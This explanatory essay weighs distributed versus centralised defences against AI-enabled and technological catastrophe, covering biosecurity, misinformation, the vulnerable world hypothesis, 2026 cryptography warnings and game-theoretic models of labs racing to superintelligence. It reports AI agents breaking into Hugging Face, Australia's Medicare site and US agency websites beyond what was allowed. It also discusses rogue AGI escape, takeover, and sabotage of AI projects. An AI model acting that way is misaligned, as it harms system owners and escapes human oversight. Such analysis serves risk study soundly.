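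A company that controls access to its models could have provided the same help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters after the incident. Anthropic has a similar programme for security professionals. Such programmes work only for defenders who join before they need them. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack.

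Not everyone can follow that advice. Hugging Face is an AI company with specialist staff and powerful hardware. A reader of its report asked what a small organisation should do, and another replied that four desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Many businesses could afford those, but they would also need someone who knew what to look for.

### Defences against disease

Biological defence has depended more on public money than on who has the best AI. Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042 ends quickly because monitoring, clean indoor air and fast vaccines are already in place. In 2025 the United States had parts of each and was cutting some of those parts.

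The American national wastewater monitoring programme covered more than 1,300 treatment sites that year, serving nearly 150 million people, a little under half of the population. The government proposed to cut its budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Most wastewater tests detect particular known germs. Metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. SecureBio, a non-profit, runs a metagenomic programme, but it covers only dozens of sites.

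The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants a vaccine to be ready within 100 days of a new threat being identified. The first Covid vaccine took 326 days. It used messenger RNA, one of the quickest vaccine methods to adapt, but in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects based on that method, worth nearly $500 million.

Measures to clean indoor air have not been widely adopted. In 2023 ASHRAE, an association of building engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols that sets how much clean air each person in a room should have. Compliance is voluntary unless a local authority writes the standard into its building rules. A landlord who installs filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would otherwise have infected.

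DNA synthesis screening has the most encouraging recent result. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing screening software could still recognise proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. The software missed many, so the researchers worked with its makers to improve it before publishing. The updated programs caught on average 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team tested only on computers and made none of the proteins.

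Several rival organisations fixed a shared weakness here without a government ordering them to, much as Critch hopes institutions will. They also relied on a gatekeeper, the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS, which holds the researchers' sensitive data and decides who may see it. The improvement protects only against customers who order from companies that screen. In May 2025 an American executive order called for new screening rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without them.

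None of these defences is especially expensive. The American cuts involve sums far below Buterin's estimate of $5 billion, but they show that even a distributed defence can depend heavily on one large funder. Hundreds of towns may collect the wastewater samples, but most of the collection could stop if a single budget line were cut.

### Defences against false information

Community Notes on X comes closer to running on volunteers alone. Any user who joins the programme can propose a note on a misleading post. The note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful, which makes it hard for one political side to take over the programme.

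Community notes reduce the spread of posts once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. They estimated how posts with a published note would have spread without one by matching them to similar posts. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12% and likes by about 13%, because most of the spreading had happened before the note appeared.

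The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that over 90% never reached the public. The average wait for those that did fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks in 2025, which is still far too long when a false story can spread in an afternoon.

AI could shorten the wait by writing notes faster. In July 2025 X began a trial that lets outside developers build AI systems to write notes, while people continue to rate them. The notes would still have to wait for ratings from enough people who disagree with one another, just as software fixes wait for maintainers. More raters would help, and so would showing them urgent notes first. Only X can make that second change, and it can also alter the rules or end the programme at any time because it owns the platform.

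## What could many actors do about a breakthrough that favours attack?

Defenders in 2025 and 2026 mostly faced kinds of attack they already understood. A distributed plan also has to work after an offence-dominant breakthrough, a discovery that makes attack require far fewer resources than any defence available at the time.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that some discoveries would require much stronger central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the encyclopaedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball largely through luck.

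Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. A bomb turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce, but nobody knew in advance that it would be so hard. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

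The vulnerable world hypothesis, as quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives Bostrom's threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction.

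In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He describes four types of vulnerability, and many actors without an enforcer could do something about each, though not equally much:

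| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration | What many actors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | Build defences in advance, if any are possible |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate the world and gain by striking first | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Make retaliation certain, for example by hiding weapons at sea |
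| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Develop a harmless substitute that costs less |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that people trigger by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Share warnings and test cautiously |

A distributed order has its best chance of coping with a technology that makes a first strike safe, because the states involved are few, identifiable and keen to survive. It could handle a worse form of global warming if the substitute for the harmful activity were good enough for people to choose it voluntarily. Otherwise, each country would prefer the others to make the sacrifice.

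Accidents are harder to prevent than they seem, because a single laboratory that disbelieves a warning can still go ahead. A warning that convinced every laboratory might be enough, since nobody wants an accident. But if ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that an experiment is safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65%. Losing control of an AI would often be this kind of accident.

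Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would take much stronger preventive policing, to deal with small groups, and much stronger global governance, to deal with states and with harms that add up. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the vulnerable world hypothesis, points out that Bostrom's claim about surveillance is narrower than the recommendation of mass surveillance people often attribute to him. He calls surveillance necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, and he also discusses its dangers. He thinks the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

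Supporters of distributed plans can reply that how dangerous an invention is depends on what was invented before it. An easily made plague would devastate a world with today's buildings and vaccine factories, but it might do limited damage in a world with clean indoor air and vaccines ready within weeks. This is a good reason to build defences early. It doesn't help against a discovery whose damage no earlier invention could limit, and a nuclear bomb that people could make at home would probably be one.

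### When good AIs cannot stop bad ones

Christiano hopes that by the time a dangerous AI escapes, aligned AI will have used up most of the "free energy", the opportunities a rogue AI could exploit. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful AIs on humanity's side could still fail to protect it. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

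One reason is that destroying something, such as a power grid, may be much easier than protecting it. Attackers and defenders are also often not competing for the same thing. If a rogue AI wanted to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, no aligned AI would already have done so, because no human wants it done.

Having far more resources than the attacker would protect the defenders against some breakthroughs that favour attack, but not all. If aligned AIs control 999 times as much computing power and industry as a rogue AI, they can mount a defence that takes 100 times the resources of the attack, but not one that takes 10,000 times.

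Buterin made a version of this reply in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a well-known scenario of AI takeover. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. He also imagined microscopic air filters inside the body, and instructions for tuning a person's immune system as soon as anyone discovers a new pathogen. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which attackers get much better technology and defenders don't. But the defence works only if the second-strongest AI is loyal and not far behind, building owners let it install the equipment, and the work is finished before the attack.

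Byrnes's argument also relies on law and ethics limiting what defenders can do. Suppose the only protection against self-replicating machines that consume living things is a second swarm, which has to spread through nature before any attack, harming wildlife and crossing every border. A rogue AI would release its swarm without hesitation, but it is hard to imagine a government approving the defensive one. Governments relax rules in emergencies, and armies are allowed to do things that companies are not. That helps when the threat is visible and there is time to respond, but much less when the defence must be in place years before anyone sees the danger.

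People may also not trust their own AIs enough to let them hack into an enemy's nuclear weapons systems or keep improving themselves without supervision, while an escaped AI would need no permission. Defenders can often get around this by using an AI's results without trusting the AI. A computer can check a proof that a program lacks some flaw, and a trial can show whether a vaccine works. But a fast-moving attack would leave no time for such checks, so people would have to authorise in advance any AI that had to respond within seconds.

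Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience will solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI disaster. He doesn't think any of these is likely to happen.

The replies show that defenders would probably win many of the contests Byrnes has in mind. But they would have to win all of them, because a rogue AI can choose the contest that most favours attack. So the dispute between gradual plans and a pivotal act depends largely on whether there is even one route to catastrophe that aligned AIs could block only by doing something people would never allow.

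### Responses that need no common enforcer

Anyone who makes a dangerous discovery can delay publishing it. This works as long as everyone who knows keeps quiet and nobody else finds the same thing. If six other groups each have a 20% chance of rediscovering a method within a year, the chance that none of them will is only about 26%. Someone therefore has to use the delay to make the method less dangerous before it gets out.

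The discoverer can use the delay to warn defenders. The recipients must be trustworthy and know how to repair the weakness. Telling more people speeds up the repair but makes a leak more likely, and a vague warning may leave defenders unsure what to fix. If every household has to act, the details can't stay private. If there is no repair, the warning mostly causes fear.

Replacing the weak system removes the problem, but only if someone has already designed a substitute and owners can install it without rebuilding everything around it. This doesn't work when the weak system is the human body.

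Deterrence can restrain governments that fear retaliation, even if nobody can repair the weakness an attack exploits. It doesn't work against attackers nobody can identify, or against the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Redundancy lets a system keep working when one part fails. If two encryption methods each have a 5% chance of failing over a decade, and their failures are independent, using both reduces the chance of exposure to 0.25%. The benefit disappears if one mathematical insight breaks both. For physical disasters, redundancy includes spare generators and stored food, which help survivors but don't stop the attack.

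Isolation is the easiest response for an actor to take alone. A hospital can disconnect its network, and an island can close its ports. Each has to notice the danger in time and manage without outside supplies. A disease that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill could get in before the ports closed.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In late 2026, governments and companies used several of these responses together after AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets people check that a software update is genuine. The most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the US standards institute, NIST, issued its first finished post-quantum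 standards, based on different mathematics, in August 2024.

The public confused two sets of discoveries, one of which concerned the new standards. On 16 November Anthropic gave outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards, and it published them two weeks later. The most prominent result was a quantum attack. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But it weakens confidence that larger versions of those standards would be as secure as people had thought.

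The other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the post-quantum standards were not affected, but they named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

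Outsiders have had to work from clues, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word differently from most people. However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that when the NSA told operators of classified networks to remove several methods, it did not claim that anyone had weakened them. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The public record establishes that some encryption in use has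 a mathematical weakness, but not which kind, or how close anyone is to a practical attack.

The American government and the AI companies coordinated the response and consulted each other on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster move in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. British and Australian agencies also joined (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). None of them could order the world's banks, phone makers and website owners to change their systems.

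Control over the research was much more centralised. Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a first look at important findings. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). Soghoian expects restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

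The warnings also caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. An American official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts. More detail would have calmed some people, but it might have shown attackers where to look.

Replacement will take from months to most of a decade:

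| Who has to move | Target date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| American federal agencies, for agreeing secret keys on their most important systems | 2030 |
| The same agencies, for digital signatures on those systems | 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards, for all of the old public-key methods | End of 2035 |

The last date comes from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report published in October (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) and summarised in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). It may already be out of date, because in early December NIST (2026) called for an aggressive acceleration, and it plans to bring the deadlines forward. But Intelligence Community News' *Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that earlier federal transitions of this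 kind took over ten years. One bottleneck is the approval of new products. President Trump's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House), gave NIST 180 days to revise its process to speed up approvals.

For secret data the real deadline is earlier than these dates suggest. Suppose the move to new encryption takes m years, data has to stay secret for s years after someone sends it, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in b years. Some of the data will be exposed if

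m + s > b.

If a hospital needs three years to switch to new encryption and must keep its records private for ten, the old encryption has to last another 13 years to keep them safe. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New encryption cannot protect copies they already hold.

Secrecy probably won't last long enough. Open-weight models caught up with Mythos at hacking in about seven months. If rivals found the hidden weaknesses as quickly, Anthropic and OpenAI might barely finish in time, but hardly anyone else would. Mathematical discoveries may spread more slowly than hacking skill, and a theoretical weakness may take years to become a usable attack. But two companies each found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others can too.

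This case was also unusually favourable, because researchers who feared quantum computers had prepared a replacement long before AI found the new weaknesses, and much of that replacement is software. CIRG advises organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them swap schemes quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives. Soghoian warns that a rushed change can itself take important systems down.

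### A cheap attack that nobody can block

Suppose the discovery is a way to make a contagious disease from ordinary supplies, the instructions are on the internet, and filters and vaccines don't stop the disease. If a million people could make it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release that year would be about 63%. Halving the number of people who could make it would only lower the chance to 39%. With a million such people, keeping the risk to 0.1% a year would require each person's chance to be about one in a billion, so education and persuasion would have to work on practically everyone.

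The earlier responses help little. It is too late for secrecy, there is no defence to install, and threats do not deter people who are willing to die. Isolated communities with their own food might survive, which could prevent extinction but not the deaths of billions.

Distributed plans are more useful before the discovery than after it. Researchers can avoid the most dangerous lines of work, journals can withhold methods, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, as many DNA companies already do. To keep customers from turning to suppliers that don't check, every state would have to compel all the suppliers on its territory to do so. This could happen without a world government, but it would involve much of the policing and coordination that Bostrom has in mind, and one lax state might be enough to defeat it. Buterin's emergency pause on AI hardware would also require some control of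 this kind.

Supporters can also argue that such a discovery may never come, and that a police power strong enough to stop it might become a permanent tyranny. That is a reasonable argument about total risk. If the discovery had a 5% chance of happening this century and the police power had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the police power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe than the discovery. With the figures reversed, the police power would look much better, if it worked. It would also have to exist before the discovery, since a government that began watching everyone after the instructions had spread would probably be too late.

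Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. A distributed plan that rejects such policing depends on one of two things being true: this kind of attack is impossible, or people will find a defence before they find the attack. If neither is true, the plan has no way to prevent the catastrophe.

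## What would stop actors from defecting if no one can enforce the rules?

Some defences, such as a bank's own computer security, work whether or not anyone keeps a promise. But distributed plans also need actors to restrain themselves. For example, DNA suppliers might turn away suspicious customers, and AI labs might agree not to build a system nobody knows how to control. Any supplier or lab may gain by defecting, which means breaking the shared restraint openly or in secret.

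### Why cheating doesn't always pay

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs decide in each round whether to hold back or race ahead. The table gives the payoff to one of them:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The lab races | 5 | 1 |

If the labs play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

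If they play repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race forever. Let w be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w / (1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

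3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. Two labs that care at least half as much about the next round as about this one can therefore restrain each other without a court or a treaty. They may still fail to, because if each expects the other to race, racing is the best reply. The weight also depends on whether a lab expects there to be a next round. A company about to run out of money has little reason to protect its future cooperation with anyone.

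### A cheat that wins for good

In this game, a player who is cheated can always retaliate in the next round. With AI that may not be true, because a lab or state that secretly built a superintelligence might use it to make retaliation impossible.

Suppose w is 0.9, well above the 0.5 that restraint needed before. A cheat now has a probability q of winning permanently, which is worth 10 a round from the start. If it fails, the cheater gets 5 once and then the usual punishment of 1 a round. The three outcomes are worth:

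- 3 / 0.1 = 30 for holding back forever
- 10 / 0.1 = 100 for a cheat that wins
- 5 + 0.9 / 0.1 = 14 for a cheat that fails

Cheating pays if

100q + 14(1 − q) > 30,

so restraint breaks once q exceeds 16/86, or about 19%. More patience hardly helps, because a patient actor also puts more value on a permanent win. Even as w approaches 1, the threshold rises only to about 22%.

Slow detection makes restraint more fragile still. If the rival takes several rounds to notice, a cheater whose bid for victory fails still collects 5 in each of those rounds:

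| Rounds before the rival responds | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 6 | 2% |
| 7 | Cheating pays even with no chance of winning |

Longer concealment would probably also improve the cheater's chance of winning, an effect the table leaves out. The threshold also falls when the rival may never find out. If half of all failed attempts stay hidden and the cheater then quietly starts holding back again, it drops from 19% to about 9%.

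Heavier punishment helps less than it seems to, because it affects only cheaters who fail. Even if they were left with nothing, the threshold would rise only from 19% to 30%. Reducing the chance of winning or the value of the prize is more effective.

Building a superintelligence may be worth less than it looks, because the builder may lose control of it. If the builder would lose control half the time and then get nothing, the threshold rises to 44%. If the builder would keep control less than 30% of the time, cheating is never worthwhile. A shared belief that the builder would probably lose control could therefore restrain actors who don't trust each other at all.

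Leaders might gamble anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Leaders who expect a rival to cheat have more reason to gamble, because holding back is no longer worth 30.

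### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) want states to lower one another's chance of achieving dominance through AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to achieve dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes.

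A rival could begin with espionage, then bribe insiders or hack the training process so that the finished AI performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that bombing would usually be necessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building its data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

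They argue that states already have a motive to act this way. A rival's superintelligence threatens them whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control and uses it against them. So a state might sabotage a project even if it believed the developers meant well.

In the repeated game, a project with a 60% chance of winning if left alone is far above the 19% threshold. Rivals would have to stop it at least 69% of the time to make cheating not worthwhile. One rival with an even chance of stopping the project isn't enough, but two with independent even chances would stop it 75% of the time. A distributed order has an advantage here because a cheater has to get past everyone who might interfere.

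More potential saboteurs also mean more false alarms. If each of five powers has a 5% chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack is about 23%. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance which projects are destabilising, make clear how they would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities. These measures would limit the damage from a mistake, but bombing the wrong data centre may still start a war.

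MAIM also depends on rivals recognising a bid for superintelligence in time, although no one agrees exactly where the threshold lies and ordinary commercial models improve every few months. Their sabotage has to do lasting damage, but a lab with good backups might lose only weeks. The developer also has to believe that its rivals would carry out the sabotage. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite decades of threats because its leaders judged correctly that nobody would go to war to stop them.

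Projects also become easier to hide as developers learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, so they focus on large data centres. That correlation is weak evidence about a small project that has found a much more efficient method. They accept that development may eventually need less centralisation, and hope AI-assisted inspections will help then.

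They present the standoff as a way to delay superintelligence while states work out how to verify one another's promises. They don't expect it to last for decades, and it should be judged on that basis. Even so, of the substitutes for an enforcer considered here, it is the only one that directly reduces a determined government's chance of winning.

### Checking chips and data centres

Verification would let rivals detect cheating sooner, which corresponds to a shorter delay in the table. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so they are easier to track than ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to register every high-end chip, its owner and each later transfer. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips at a site, and tamper-evident cameras could show whether any had been removed.

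The chips could also do some of the checking:

- **Location:** a chip exchanges signals with several known landmarks and measures the delays. This gives its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to tell which country it is in.
- **Permission:** a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a fresh cryptographic signature from its provider.
- **Connections:** a chip links only to others on an approved list, so nobody can secretly combine thousands of them to train a large model.

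Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these measures to be perfect. They propose them mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but great powers could use similar checks on each other. An inspector who can tell whether a lab is training a forbidden model, however, may also learn the lab's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code on site and report only whether the lab was complying. Both sides would have to trust that AI, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

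Repeated checks can be useful even if each is unreliable. If an inspection has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that the project goes undetected through four independent inspections is about 24%. But if the project is hidden somewhere inspectors never visit, the inspections aren't independent, and repeating them doesn't make detection more likely.

Chip checks also can't detect everything that matters. A lab could keep its promise not to train a large model while its researchers look for better methods in small experiments, then train the model very quickly once the promise lapses. Permission signatures would also give somebody the power to switch off other people's computers. If one government held all the keys, it would become a securing actor through the supply chain. Requiring several independent parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would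 also make it harder to stop a cheat quickly.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make recklessness expensive without anyone having to predict which lab will be reckless. Buterin's proposed liability rules rely on this, and lawyers are already testing it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class-action suit against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue under California's anti-hacking law that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Companies take such claims seriously enough to warn investors about them. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

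Liability fits a distributed plan because any victim can sue, even if the government chooses not to act. It works best when the harm leaves surviving victims and a solvent defendant. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a twentieth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to avoid the largest disasters. There may be no court after an irreversible catastrophe, and a company that won permanent power could ignore the judgment.

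Insurance would help with the first problem by making a company pay before anything goes wrong. An insurer could charge a careless lab more, or refuse to cover it until it improved its security. But insurers limit how much they will pay out, and an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage has no reason to worry about damage beyond that. Governments would probably also have to make insurance compulsory, because the labs most willing to take risks would be the least likely to buy it.

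Liability also relies on an enforcer within each country. That is compatible with a distributed exit, since no single court has authority over every country. But a Californian court has little power over a Chinese lab, and none over a government's secret project.

### The "morally binding" commitment of 2026

The clearest recent example of promises without an enforcer is a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed it with President Trump. They said their companies would adopt internal controls, give a team responsibility for them, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text left open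 the possibility of making these steps law later.

Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but didn't say what they would be. Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions unanswered.

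The accord became more definite in early December, when the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

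Even full compliance would not be restraint in the prisoner's dilemma sense, because none of the steps limits how powerful a model a company may build. The accord could still make later restraint easier, because a company that already has an independent auditor can more readily prove to its rivals that it has stopped training, if it lets the auditor tell them.

At present, news of serious problems spreads slowly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent lab, found that OpenAI's agents had also accessed the websites of two American government agencies without OpenAI noticing. These were accidents, but if a company can miss what its own agents are doing, its rivals are unlikely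 to detect a deliberate breach of an agreement within a round or two.

In December several labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also signed ten principles of responsible development after a meeting with King Charles, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Such pledges can restrain a company that wants customers, employees and governments to trust it, if someone notices when it breaks them. But they are weak evidence of what the company would do if keeping them hurt its business.

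In a LessWrong comment, Charbel-Raphael called a published safety standard "cheap talk", meaning a statement that reveals little about the speaker because making it requires no sacrifice. A pause is better evidence because the company has to give something up. Outside verification could also make a standard credible. Charbel-Raphael would welcome an externally verified standard from Anthropic, but thinks the main obstacle is political will.

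### Pausing first and waiting for others

A company could offer to stop only if its competitors stop too. This seems to avoid the danger of holding back alone, but in the United States it creates a legal risk, because competitors who agree to limit production may be forming a cartel. Customers could sue over such an agreement, and might even argue that executives made one just by publicly calling for a slowdown.

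Antitrust law protects customers from cartels, but it also discourages companies from having the conversations they would need to agree on restraint. A government that wanted a slowdown could remove most of this obstacle.

A company that stops by itself needs no agreement. This strategy, called SURA for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", was fiercely debated in late 2026. Scott Alexander, who coined the name, opposed it. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that the best outcome would be a mutual pause that included governments, and the second best would be a pause among the companies that care most about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but he thought the practical differences between the two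 sides were smaller than they looked.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading lab stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. It would invite other companies and countries to join and help strengthen the definition. If they didn't join, it would resume training.

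The payoffs from the repeated game show when pausing first could be worth trying. Suppose two labs are racing and expect to continue, which is worth 10 to each at a weight of 0.9. If one pauses for a round, it gets 0 for that round. If the rival follows, both hold back from then on, which is worth 27 to the first lab. If the rival doesn't, the first lab resumes racing, which is worth 9. The pause is worthwhile if the rival's chance of following is above one in eighteen, or about 6%.

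Pausing first is much riskier if one round could decide everything. If pausing gives the rival a 10% chance of winning for good and leaving the first lab with nothing, the rival must be about 12% likely to follow for the pause to be worthwhile. If it gives the rival a 50% chance, the rival must be 61% likely to follow. A lab should therefore try a conditional pause early, while it has a comfortable lead and nobody is close to a decisive system.

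Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects that trailing companies would catch up during a pause. A leading company needs its lead, and some market power, to afford expensive precautions, so the pause might replace careful competition with riskier competition. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. The objection is strong against an indefinite pause but much weaker against a two-month pause by a lab with a seven-month lead, especially if the lab spends the pause on alignment.

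Irving also disputes the assumption that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires them to act later on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. If Google announced that it had stopped, OpenAI would have to decide whether to believe it, and any doubt would be a reason to keep training. In Irving's version, a lab still has to judge whether others have followed, but it has already stopped by then, so doubt is no longer automatically a reason to keep training.

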